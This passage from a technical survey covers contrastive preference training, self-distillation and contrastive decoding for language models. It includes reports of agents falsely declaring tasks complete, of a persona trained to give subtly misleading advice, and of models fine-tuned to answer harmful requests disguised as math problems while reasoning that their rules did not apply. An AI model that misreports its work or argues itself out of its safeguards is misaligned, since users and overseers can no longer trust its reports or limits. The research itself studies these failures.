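If the student wrote both responses, one with the constitution and one without, they would no longer differ in authorship. If the student is too weak to follow the constitution well, GLM could write both instead. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) describes a partial fix from supervised training. The model being trained rewrites other models' answers in its own style, and the researchers match the length of those answers to the model's usual length.

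Measuring what the negatives contribute requires a comparison like the one in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), which varies only the source of the rejected responses and keeps the prompts, chosen responses and training settings the same. Open Character Training doesn't include such a comparison, or one with supervised training on the chosen responses alone. The chosen responses may well account for most of the training's effect, since *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that their quality affects results more than the quality of the rejected ones.

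Some evidence suggests that negatives help when one model writes both the preferred and rejected responses. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a single teacher answered under opposing instructions to think lightly or heavily, and DPO on those pairs gave higher average accuracy than supervised fine-tuning. This result concerns reasoning length and may not carry over to character.

### Distilling a constitution without rejected responses

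Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, avoided the difference in authorship by using a frozen copy of the student as the teacher. This is the on-policy distillation used in the QASPER experiments, with the constitution added to the copy's prompt only. Training reduces the *reverse* Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over the student's outputs instead of the teacher's:

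$$\sum_y p_{\text{new}}(y \mid q)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid q)}{p(y \mid \text{constitution}, q)}.$$

This is zero when the student behaves as if the constitution were in its prompt. DPO at β = 1 would have the same optimum if the chosen responses came from the prompted copy and the rejected ones from the unprompted copy. At that setting, the negative in theory changes only the path of training, not the optimum. A smaller β takes the model beyond the prompted copy's behaviour.

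Distillation also penalises some of the student's ordinary behaviour, even without rejected responses. The student generates the training answers, and the loss lowers the probability of tokens that are less likely under the prompted copy than under the student.

Dhoot and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Gemma models on open-ended decisions, using twelve versions of a constitution that described a specific degree of caution about money. A model with this character takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but takes a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. For comparison, they trained other copies directly on the benchmark's multiple-choice format, one of them with DPO on 600 pairs.

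When the format changed, for example when the menu of options was removed, the best distilled Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for the copies trained on the benchmark. On Gemma, the benchmark-trained copies did as well as the distilled models or better. Distillation also had the side effect of making all four models favor immediate rewards more, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question near the point where the gamble and the sure payment were equally good.

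These results show that a model can acquire a disposition without rejected responses. They do not rule out a benefit from adding rejected responses, because the DPO copies also differed in their training questions, answer format and source of responses. The DPO negatives were answers that maximised expected winnings, not the model's outputs without the constitution.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a character survives further training. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, on documents about a constitution. They then generated answers from the model with the constitution in the prompt, filtered out inconsistent ones, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Finally, they used reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether answers followed the rules.

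Next they rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. For 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning beforehand included an argument that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

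This is a much harsher test than asking a model to drop its persona, so it doesn't show that Open Character Training produces a more durable character. A fair comparison would put both kinds of model through the same later training.

### Caricatured negatives

A model instructed to be harmful may give exaggerated, openly malicious responses. Training against these responses could teach it to avoid open malice without correcting subtler failures.

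In an invented example, a user asks how to invest some savings, and the model gives sound, subtly misleading or openly malicious advice. The last two columns show the optimum at β = 0.1 when one model writes all the responses. The same formula describes reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of weight β if the preference model has learned the log-ratio exactly.

| Advice | No instruction | Good instruction | Bad instruction | Trained on good over bad | Trained on good over none |
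|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Subtly misleading | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Openly malicious | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Sound and misleading advice are both nine times as likely under the good instruction as under the bad one, so they have the same log-ratio. Training on the opposing pair therefore removes openly malicious advice but leaves sound and misleading advice in their original proportion of two to one. Leaving the instruction out works better here because the good instruction makes sound advice more common and misleading advice slightly less common. The comparison would have a different result if the good instruction had no effect on misleading advice, or if the bad one produced a lot of it.

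Some evidence from RLCD fits this account. Yang and colleagues removed many mentions of politeness from their prompts because the model quickly learned that opening with "Thank you" or "Sorry" raised its reward. When they used prompts only about harmlessness, the trained model often gave harmless replies that were unrelated to the conversation. When asked only about harm, GPT-4 still preferred the trained model to the untrained one 80.8% of the time.

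RLCD's preference models also did poorly on pairs that people had labelled. They matched the human choice on 52.4% to 55.9% of harmlessness pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and on 64.4% to 66.7% of helpfulness pairs. They may have learned to detect blatant harm, which distinguishes few of the human-labelled pairs. RLAIF's models did worse on harmlessness (35.6% and 45.7%) even though their training data was made without any bad instruction, so the task was also hard for models of that size.

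Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They used the sign of *R* to predict which of two responses GPT-4 would prefer. On pairs that the model had written under opposing prompts, the prediction was right 77.4% of the time for Llama2-7B and 81.6% for Llama2-13B. On PKU-SafeRLHF's original pairs, those figures fell to 53.8% and 54.4%. Llama2-70B, asked directly which response was better, agreed with GPT-4 on about 65% of both sets, so the original pairs were not much harder in general. The contrast between the prompts evidently captured what separated the model's own good and bad responses, but little of what separated other responses. This doesn't prove that the negatives were caricatures, because differences in style between the two sets may explain part of the gap.

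A model can also learn to give empty, harmless replies without a bad instruction. When Yang and colleagues gave RLAIF's judge worked examples that focused on harmlessness, the resulting model answered many different questions by saying it wasn't sure how to help, apparently because the scoring gave too little weight to helpfulness.

More specific instructions may produce better negatives. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed descriptions reduce the contrast to one static pattern. They had the model consider what would make a good or bad answer to the particular question before writing it. GPT-4's judgments matched 91.5% of the resulting labels, compared with 75.5% for RLCD's fixed descriptions. However, label accuracy alone doesn't show that the negatives are better, because an exaggeratedly bad answer is also very easy to label correctly.

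Open Character Training suggests that a detailed constitution can produce subtler bad behaviour. Its harmful persona is meant to give advice that seems useful but misleads. When a user said they were fed up with their husband, the trained model asked leading questions that nudged them towards leaving, whereas a model from earlier work suggested hiring a hitman. Maiya and colleagues offer this as an anecdote. They used such responses as the chosen responses in training, to create a harmful model for study. Using them as negatives instead, and counting open and subtle failures separately, would test whether a better-written bad instruction solves the problem.

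## Token-by-token training signals from added or spoiled hints

A preference pair gives one label to a whole response. In mathematics, where a solution can run to thousands of tokens, that label doesn't identify which steps were good. *On-policy self-distillation*, or OPSD, gives every token its own score:

1. The model, acting as the student, writes a solution to a problem.
2. A frozen copy of the model, acting as the teacher, receives the same problem with a hint, usually a worked solution. It assigns a probability to each token the student wrote.
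3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher rated it higher than the student did, and less likely if the teacher rated it lower.

On-policy distillation, which increased evidence bypass in the QASPER experiments, normally needs a larger teacher. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes the teacher in OPSD as "the same model, better informed".

For problem *x*, the score of the student's token *y*<sub>t</sub> is

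$$e_{c,t} = \log p_T(y_t \mid x, \text{correct solution}, y_{<t}) - \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where *p*<sub>T</sub> comes from the teacher, *p*<sub>S</sub> from the student, and *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the text written so far. This is the log-ratio again, with the hint as the context and the student's own run as the degraded branch. Some versions use *e*<sub>c,t</sub> as a reward for the token. Others compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible next token.

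When someone uses the model, it will have the photograph or document but not the hint. Training therefore aims to make the model reason as well without the hint as it does with it, but the model may also copy the hint's other, unwanted effects on the teacher's writing.

### What the score rewards

A hint affects style tokens more than mathematical ones. In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) sorted tokens into mathematical ones, such as numbers and operators, and style tokens, such as "Wait", "Therefore" and paragraph breaks. The average absolute value of *e*<sub>c,t</sub> was 0.263 on style tokens and 0.083 on mathematical ones. A teacher that already has the solution writes shorter, more assertive text and has little need to stop and reconsider. They also trained Qwen3-8B with four existing methods based on such scores. All four made its answers to mathematics problems shorter, and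 two, including OPSD, became unstable, with sharp drops in reward.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher given a hint can penalise words that express useful doubt. They used a larger teacher that had seen the answer to score solutions written by Qwen3-1.7B. In one solution that ended correctly, "but" scored −12.70, which means the teacher assigned it a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. "Maybe" scored −1.64. Without the hint, the teacher tended to favour such words.

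They then used OPSD on five *thinking models*, which write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell for all five, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. Further runs with Qwen3-1.7B separate the effect of the hint from that of distillation:

| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2 | 3.85 |
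| Larger model, no hint | 39.2 | 3.79 |
| Larger model with worked solution | 35.0 | 2.54 |
| Own copy with worked solution | 30.8 | – |

With the same larger teacher, adding the solution turned a gain of 2.0 points into a loss of 2.2. In tests of OPSD, the harm appeared mainly when the models could write very long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did at least as well as before training. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the full solution.

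The evidence is mixed on whether the models got worse because they stopped correcting themselves. Across the five models, backtracking words such as "wait" and "actually" fell only from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens, and Kaur and colleagues say they have not established a cause. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that hints lowered the probability of such words both in short, direct answers and in long chains of reasoning. Yet training on the direct answers raised accuracy, while training on the long chains lowered it. Relaxing the loss on those words barely changed how often the student used them.

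### Empty and unrelated hints

OPSD can improve a model even when the teacher sees a solution to an unrelated problem, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on passing on what the right solution contains. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it not to treat this as a hint. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 28.5% to 45.0% with the right solution and to 55.8% with the unrelated one. The unrelated solution did better than the right one in eight of nine combinations of model and test. The type of text still mattered, as physics problems with their solutions lowered accuracy and left many answers stuck in repetition.

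Part of the explanation is a difference between teacher and student unrelated to the hint. Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, which OPSD experiments often turn on for the teacher and off for the student. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, divided the gap between the teacher's and student's predictions into parts. For Qwen3-1.7B, the thinking-mode setting accounted for 55.0% of the gap, the content of the solution for 29.6%, and the wording around the hint for 15.4%. For the 4B model, the content of the solution accounted for only 17.3%.

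In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) kept the teacher and student in different thinking modes but removed the hint. After 100 updates, tested with thinking off, students whose teacher had seen only the problem scored 15.2 points higher at 4B and 8.6 points higher at 8B than those whose teacher had the solution. At 1.7B the lead was 1.4 points, which could be chance. Qiu and Agarwal call this *reasoning arbitrage*, because the model in one mode improves by learning from itself in the other.

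Zhang and colleagues found a modest benefit from the solution when they tested with thinking switched on. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points with no hint, 1.7 with the answer to another problem and 3.1 with a polished solution. Halfway through training, SmolLM3-3B scored 2.0 points higher with the full reasoning trace than with no hint, but by the end both versions had fallen below the original model. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared complete solutions with outlines, such as a named strategy or a problem category, in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* and found that the best choice varied with the task and the size of the student.

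Giving the teacher the solution makes it much better at solving problems. Hossain and colleagues cut off student solutions partway and had the model continue them with different hints. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Hint | Failed solutions, 1.7B | Failed solutions, 4B | Successful solutions, 1.7B | Successful solutions, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
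| Correct solution | 77 | 67 | 99 | 99 |
| Final answer only | 61 | 59 | 98 | 98 |
| Solution to another problem | 32 | 37 | 91 | 93 |
| Empty hint | 37 | 41 | 94 | 96 |
| None | 37 | 50 | 95 | 97 |

Here the hint's content clearly matters, because empty and unrelated hints gave no improvement. But a teacher that can finish a solution may still score its tokens poorly. Qiu and Agarwal showed the teacher partial solutions that contained a known error and asked whether each was correct so far. Even with the worked solution, the teacher flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of them as incorrect. In most settings, the size of the disagreement between teacher and student was also little better than chance at separating wrong solutions from right ones. The teacher may be solving the problem again from the hint without detecting where the student went wrong.

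### What the student cannot copy

There is also a mathematical limit on imitating a teacher that sees more than the student does. Suppose that several hints *h* fit everything the student knows at some point in its solution. Hossain and colleagues prove that the student minimises its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher by averaging the teacher's predictions:

$$p^*(y) = \sum_h P(h)\, p_T(y \mid h).$$

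The remaining loss equals the mutual information between the hint and the teacher's next token, which measures how much the hint determines that token. Further training can't remove this loss unless the student learns to work out the missing information.

Suppose the student has written "so the remainder is", and two solutions are equally plausible. Given one solution, the teacher assigns "7" a probability of 0.9 and "2" a probability of 0.1. Given the other, it does the reverse. The student can do no better than assign each number 0.5, which leaves a loss of 0.37. Suppose also that either solution lowers the teacher's probability of "Wait" from 0.30 to 0.05. The student can copy that change exactly, because it doesn't depend on which solution is right. Training can therefore teach the student the teacher's confidence without the knowledge behind it.

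The proof covers the plain divergence, but many OPSD runs cap each token's contribution to the loss. A problem also normally determines its answer, so a capable enough student could in principle work out what the hint says. The limit applies to whatever the student can't yet derive.

Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, observed the same pattern in agents on multi-turn tasks. One task was to fetch a user's music recommendations and find the most frequent artist. With a hint that named the right source, the agent finished in two turns. After OPSD training and without the hint, it also finished in two turns, but it fetched playlists instead, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable it had never set. In the worst case, the trained agents did worse than the untrained model.

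Su and colleagues also use a hint, but they train the student with reinforcement learning instead of having it imitate the hinted copy. When most attempts at a task fail, they add a short instruction to the agent's prompt, let it try again, and train on the results with GRPO, the method that PAPO extends. The average score was 7% to 58% higher, in relative terms, than with GRPO alone.

Another option is to score only the solutions where the hint makes little difference. Hossain and colleagues trained on solutions that reached the right answer, and usually gave the teacher one of the student's failed attempts at the same problem as the hint. Accuracy rose by 3.6, 3.8 and 3.2 points for the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models, compared with 3.1, 2.0 and 0.1 points for ordinary OPSD. The difference at 1.7B could be due to chance. The method also needs eight attempts at each problem.

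### RLCSD: subtracting the effect of a wrong hint

Pan and colleagues' method, RLCSD, tries to remove the part of the score that comes from having any hint at all. It scores the student's solution twice, once with a correct solution as the hint and once with a wrong one. The second score is

$$e_{w,t} = \log p_T(y_t \mid x, \text{wrong solution}, y_{<t}) - \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and the training signal is the difference:

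$$e_{\text{ctr},t} = e_{c,t} - e_{w,t}.$$

The student's own probability cancels out, so the comparison is now between two hints instead of between a hint and no hint. The wrong solutions are the student's own failed attempts at the problem. The teacher receives them in the same template as correct ones, including the label "Correct final answer", so that it relies on both equally.

In the invented example below, the right intermediate result is 12.

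| Token | Student | Correct hint | Wrong hint | *e*<sub>c</sub> | *e*<sub>w</sub> | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0.00 |
| "12" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | +0.69 | −1.10 | +1.79 |
| "15" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | −1.79 | +0.69 | −2.48 |

Both hints make "Wait" less likely by the same factor, so the penalty disappears. If the correct hint had lowered its probability to 0.05, a penalty of 0.69 would remain. Pan and colleagues likewise found that subtraction narrowed the gap between style and mathematical tokens but did not close it.

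Wrong solutions fail in different ways, so a comparison against only one is noisy. RLCSD averages the teacher's probabilities over four wrong solutions before taking the logarithm. The hints never include the solution being scored, because the teacher would then assign high probability to every token in it.

#### Keeping the verifier's verdict

Even the cleaned signal can favour a token in a wrong solution or penalise one in a right solution. RLCSD therefore lets a program that checks the final answer decide the direction of each update. It keeps the sign of GRPO's normalised reward for the solution, called the *advantage A*, and uses the token signal only to change its size:

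$$r_t = 0.5 \tanh\!\left(\frac{e_{\text{ctr},t}}{1.3}\right), \qquad \tilde A_t = \begin{cases} \max(0,\, A + r_t) & \text{if } A \ge 0, \\ \min(0,\, A + r_t) & \text{if } A < 0. \end{cases}$$

The function tanh keeps *r*<sub>t</sub> between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, so correct attempts have an advantage of 1 and incorrect ones −1. A token with a signal of +2 has an *r*<sub>t</sub> of 0.46, which raises its advantage to 1.46 in a correct attempt and −0.54 in an incorrect one. Training still discourages the token in the incorrect attempt, but less strongly.

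The limits at zero matter when the advantage is small. If seven of eight attempts are right, each right solution has an advantage of only 0.38. A signal of −2 would lower this to −0.08, and training would then discourage a token in a correct solution, so RLCSD sets the result to 0. The 70% to 80% or so of tokens with an *r*<sub>t</sub> close to zero keep the ordinary advantage.

#### Results

The figures below are average accuracies on three mathematics competitions and on Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth.

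| Model and task | Before (%) | OPSD (%) | GRPO (%) | RLCSD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 51.9 | 52.6 | 55.1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 75.5 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 76.6 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 79.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, mathematics | 77.3 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, logic | 47.6 | 50.3 | 53.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | 60.1 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 68.2 |
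| Qwen3-8B, logic | 59.6 | 59.0 | 66.0 | 69.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B, logic | 56.2 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 66.1 |

RLCSD had the highest average in every row, ahead of GRPO, which uses no hints, and three other self-distillation methods. It led GRPO by 3.3 to 7.4 points on the logic puzzles but by only 0.1 to 1.4 points on mathematics. Its answers did not get shorter during training.

The wrong hint accounts for the improvement over GRPO. When Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the same method but only the correct hint, it scored 74.8% on mathematics and 61.5% on logic, below GRPO on both. Using one wrong solution instead of four gave 76.8% and 64.4%. Of the method's other parts, removing the verifier's verdict and keeping the token signal lowered scores the most, to 75.7% and 62.4%. Adding the contrast to ordinary OPSD helped less, by about one point on each task.

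The subtraction probably leaves one difference in style. In the main experiments, the correct solutions came from the dataset and the wrong ones from the student, so their writing styles differed even though they used the same templates. The signal may therefore reward the dataset's phrasing as well as its mathematics. The same problem arises when different models write the two responses in a preference pair. RLCSD can also use one of the student's own correct attempts as the correct hint, and comparing the two versions would show how much it matters who wrote the hint.

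*Purified OPSD* (2026) adds a teacher that sees the solution without the question, and discounts whatever that teacher predicts, since the student could only learn those predictions by memorising the solution. Qiu and Agarwal tested this method with thinking switched on for both teacher and student. In that setting, a teacher without a hint starts out identical to the student and gives it no training signal, so any benefit must come from the added solution and its wording. After 100 updates, the Qwen3 models were 0.7 to 1.9 points more accurate than before training, while ordinary OPSD left them 1.9 to 3.6 points less accurate. Evidently, a worked solution can help when training discounts some of its side effects.

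### Negative Self-Distillation

*Negative Self-Distillation* (NSD; Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses no correct solutions. It pushes the model away from a copy of itself that has received a bad instruction. After solving a problem, the model writes an instruction that should make someone get that problem wrong. The instruction begins "You are a student who", describes a bad habit and a tempting shortcut, and forbids the check that would catch the mistake.

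RLCD also used instructions to behave badly, but it trained on responses written under those instructions, which could be caricatures. In NSD, the student writes all the text normally, and the instruction affects only how a frozen copy scores it. Training can therefore discourage only tokens that the student writes.

For each token, NSD compares the frozen copy's probability with the bad instruction, *p*<sub>neg</sub>, and without it, *p*<sub>ref</sub>. The *gate* is

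$$G_t = \max\big(0,\; p_{\text{neg}}(y_t) - p_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big),$$

and the penalty that training tries to reduce is

$$\frac{G_t}{2 - p_S(y_t)}.$$

Suppose a token has probability 0.6 under the bad instruction, 0.4 normally and 0.5 in the student. The gate is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.2/1.5, or about 0.13. If the bad instruction had made the token less likely, the gate and the penalty would both be zero.

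The gate subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms, so it gives little weight to rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the gate is only 0.04 and the log-ratio is 1.61, whereas a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a gate of 0.2 and a log-ratio of 0.41.

The shape of the penalty protects ordinary language. An older penalty for unwanted tokens, −log(1 − *p*<sub>S</sub>), grows without limit as the student becomes certain, and it pushes hardest on tokens such as punctuation that the student has good reason to be certain about. With a gate of *G*, its push on a token's raw score is *G p*<sub>S</sub>. The push from NSD's penalty is

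$$G\,\frac{p_S(1-p_S)}{(2-p_S)^2}.$$

For a gate of 0.2 and a student probability of 0.99, the older penalty pushes with a force of 0.198, while NSD's penalty pushes with about 0.002. The drawback is that NSD also does little to correct mistakes the student makes with near certainty.

#### Gains and ablations

Pei and colleagues used NSD to train Qwen3 models on mathematics problems without their answers, then tested them on seven benchmarks, with thinking switched off throughout. NSD raised average accuracy by 2.3 points at 1.7B, 7.5 at 4B and 6.0 at 8B. OPSD, which used the correct solutions, raised it by 1.1, 1.0 and 0.3 points. The 4B model used words such as "Wait" 7.5 times per answer after NSD, compared with 3.6 before training and 2.2 after OPSD.

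Some of this gain may come from reasoning that the model could already do in thinking mode. With thinking off, NSD raised the 4B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 23.8% to 35.8%, but the model scored 75.8% with thinking on before any NSD training. When Pei and colleagues tested in thinking mode, the average gain from NSD across seven benchmarks was 3.0 points, and more than half of that came from one benchmark.

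The content of the bad instruction mattered less than one might expect. On four benchmarks, instructions based on the problem alone improved the 4B model by 7.3 points, compared with 7.8 for instructions based on both the problem and the student's latest solution. Replacing the instruction with an irrelevant Wikipedia article also gave competitive results. Such an article doesn't describe any particular error, so NSD may mostly be teaching the model to avoid what it writes when distracted.

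The Wikipedia version also had the cleanest signal, as measured by the ratio of the signal's size on style tokens to its size on mathematical ones. This ratio was 2.6 for the Wikipedia version's gate, about 3.5 for the written instructions, and 5.4 for OPSD's loss. The Wikipedia version was not the most accurate, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how well a signal will train a model.

NSD also includes an anchor to the frozen copy. For each token the student writes, it adds

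$$0.01\; p_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}{p_S(y_t)}$$

to the loss. Without this term, training became erratic and collapsed after about 120 steps. Pei and colleagues describe it as an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which would pull the student back towards the frozen copy's whole distribution. But NSD calculates the term only for tokens the student samples, and this changes its effect. Averaged over those samples, its gradient is the gradient of

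$$-0.01 \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p_S(y),$$

which is lowest when the student puts all its probability on the frozen copy's favourite token. The anchor therefore makes the student more decisive as well as keeping it close to the copy, and that alone could raise average accuracy without any bad instruction.

Greater decisiveness is unlikely to explain everything. A model that only became more decisive would usually solve fewer different problems over repeated attempts, but the share of problems that the 4B model solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 8.3 percentage points. Training with the anchor alone and the gate fixed at zero would show how much the bad instruction contributes.

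## Subtracting degraded-input predictions while the model writes

Contrastive decoding applies the contrast at every token the model writes, so an engineer can change its strength, or turn it off, without retraining. Shi and colleagues call their version for documents *context-aware decoding*, or CAD. Each token takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the document, the question and the answer written so far.
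2. Run it again on the question and the answer so far, without the document.
3. Combine the two runs' raw scores for every possible next token, and choose the token from the result.

With ℓ<sub>full</sub> and ℓ<sub>deg</sub> as the raw scores (*logits*) from the two runs, the new probabilities are

$$\operatorname{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{full}}(y) - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{deg}}(y)\big] \;\propto\; p_{\text{full}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{full}}(y)}{p_{\text{deg}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

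The softmax function turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and a larger α gives more weight to the log-ratio. For the two invented bananas, with the photograph as the context, the rule gives:

| Answer | Ordinary | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: green (correct) | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Case A: yellow | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Case A: other | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
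| Case B: yellow (correct) | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Case B: brown | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Case B: green | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The subtraction corrects the answer in case A and spoils it in case B, where "brown" is already narrowly ahead at α = 0.5.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, prove that these probabilities *q* are the ones that minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{full}}) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{deg}}), \quad \text{where } \eta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

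The first term keeps the result close to the prediction with the context. The second term rewards distance from the prediction without the context, even when that prediction was right.

The decoding rule has the same form as the idealised DPO optimum derived earlier, with α equal to 1/β. The match is exact only for one-token answers, because decoding rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 at each token, while the DPO optimum rescales them once over whole responses.

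### What the visual versions degrade

Methods for images use essentially the same subtraction but differ in what the second run receives.

| Method | Input to the second run | Weight of the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| VCD (visual contrastive decoding) | The photograph with added noise | Constant |
| M3ID (multi-modal mutual information decoding) | No image | Grows as the answer gets longer |
| ICD (instruction contrastive decoding) | The photograph and a misleading instruction | Constant |
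| SID (self-introspective decoding) | Only the least informative parts of the image | Constant |

Leng and colleagues introduced VCD and set α to 1. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024) introduced ICD. One of ICD's misleading instructions begins "You are a confused object detector" and asks for a fuzzy impression of the image. STIC and Negative Self-Distillation use similar bad instructions, but ICD does not train on the resulting outputs.

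SID works on image tokens, the pieces into which a vision-language model divides a picture. *CRoPS* (2026) says that SID scores each image token by the attention it receives and keeps only the lowest-scoring ones for the second run. The second run therefore still has part of the image, but not the parts that mattered most.

M3ID has a more elaborate justification. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, compared LLaVA's predictions with and without the image as it wrote descriptions. The two sets of predictions moved closer together as the text got longer, and absent objects became more common. So they model the ordinary log-probabilities at token *t* as a mixture,

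$$\ell_{\text{full}} = \gamma_t\,\ell^* + (1-\gamma_t)\,\ell_{\text{deg}}, \quad \text{with } \gamma_t = e^{-\lambda t},$$

where ℓ* stands for the predictions of a model whose use of the image does not fade. Solving for ℓ* gives

$$\ell^* = \ell_{\text{full}} + (e^{\lambda t} - 1)(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{deg}}),$$

which is the CAD rule with an α that grows over time. If λ were 0.02, α would be 0.22 at the tenth token, 1.7 at the fiftieth and 6.4 at the hundredth.

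The two runs can also agree because the text already written makes the next word likely, as with "Nintendo Wii console". Favero and colleagues therefore switch off the subtraction whenever the model's top token is probable enough. They also use M3ID to make preference pairs for DPO, with M3ID's output as the chosen response and text written without the image as the rejected one.

In *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Lee, Tsai and Chiu (2024) added two more kinds of degradation. One shrinks the image to a thirty-second of its width and height and enlarges it again. The other uses an image editor to insert the object the question asks about. If the question is whether there is a dog, the second run receives the picture with a dog added, and subtracting its prediction makes "yes" less likely when the original has no dog. The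 best degradation varied between models and tests, so Lee and colleagues combined several. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that none of these methods reduces hallucination.

### Removing implausible tokens

A ratio of two probabilities can be large even when both are tiny. Suppose that in case B a stray copyright symbol has probability 0.001 with the photograph and 0.000001 without it. At α = 1, its weight before rescaling is 0.001² / 0.000001 = 1. The weights of "brown" and "yellow" are 0.90 and 0.42, so "©" would be the most likely answer to a question about a banana.

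Leng and colleagues prevent this with a *plausibility constraint*, which they took from earlier work that subtracted a small model's predictions from a large one's. They keep only tokens that satisfy

$$p_{\text{full}}(y) \ge 0.1\,\max_w p_{\text{full}}(w)$$

and set the probability of all others to zero. In case B the cutoff is 0.06, which removes the copyright symbol but keeps "brown". The constraint filters out nonsense, not plausible mistakes. It also limits where the subtraction can act. Once the top token's probability exceeds about 0.91, no other token can reach a tenth of it, and the contrast has no effect.

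CAD's formula has no such cutoff. When Jiang and colleagues ran it on Mistral-7B at α = 1, some answers turned into rows of underscores, and one became a copyright notice for a homework website. They attribute this to tokens that the model gave almost no probability when it ran without the document.

Subtraction can also change when an answer stops. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama-3-8B should answer "Sudan", but with strong subtraction it went on to copy a whole sentence from the document. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". A plausibility constraint may not help, since stopping and continuing can both be plausible.

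### Results on documents

Shi and colleagues tested CAD in 2023 on models now far out of date. They set α to 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. In MemoTrap, the model has to give a familiar proverb an unfamiliar ending, such as "Better late than" followed by "early". In NQ-Swap, the answer in a document is replaced with a different name or date, and the replacement is scored as correct. The summary scores come from a classifier that predicts whether the article supports the summary.

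| Test | LLaMA-30B: ordinary | LLaMA-30B: CAD | FLAN-T5-11B: ordinary | FLAN-T5-11B: CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-DM news summaries | 76.8 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| XSum news summaries | 47.7 | 66.4 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| MemoTrap | 25.8 | 50.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| NQ-Swap | 9.6 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| Natural Questions, unaltered | 23.8 | 34.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

LLaMA-30B, which had no instruction training, gained much more than the instruction-trained FLAN-T5. The only decline was on unaltered documents, for a model whose training included those questions.

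*Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (Xu, 2023) repeated the news experiments with eight models and added two datasets in which the summary has to answer a question. With α at 0.3, average factuality rose by 2.6 to 7.9 points on the four datasets. Overlap with human summaries rose slightly on news but fell by 0.6 and 0.7 points on the other two. Models that were already accurate had little to gain. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 97.5 for factuality on medical questions both with and without CAD.

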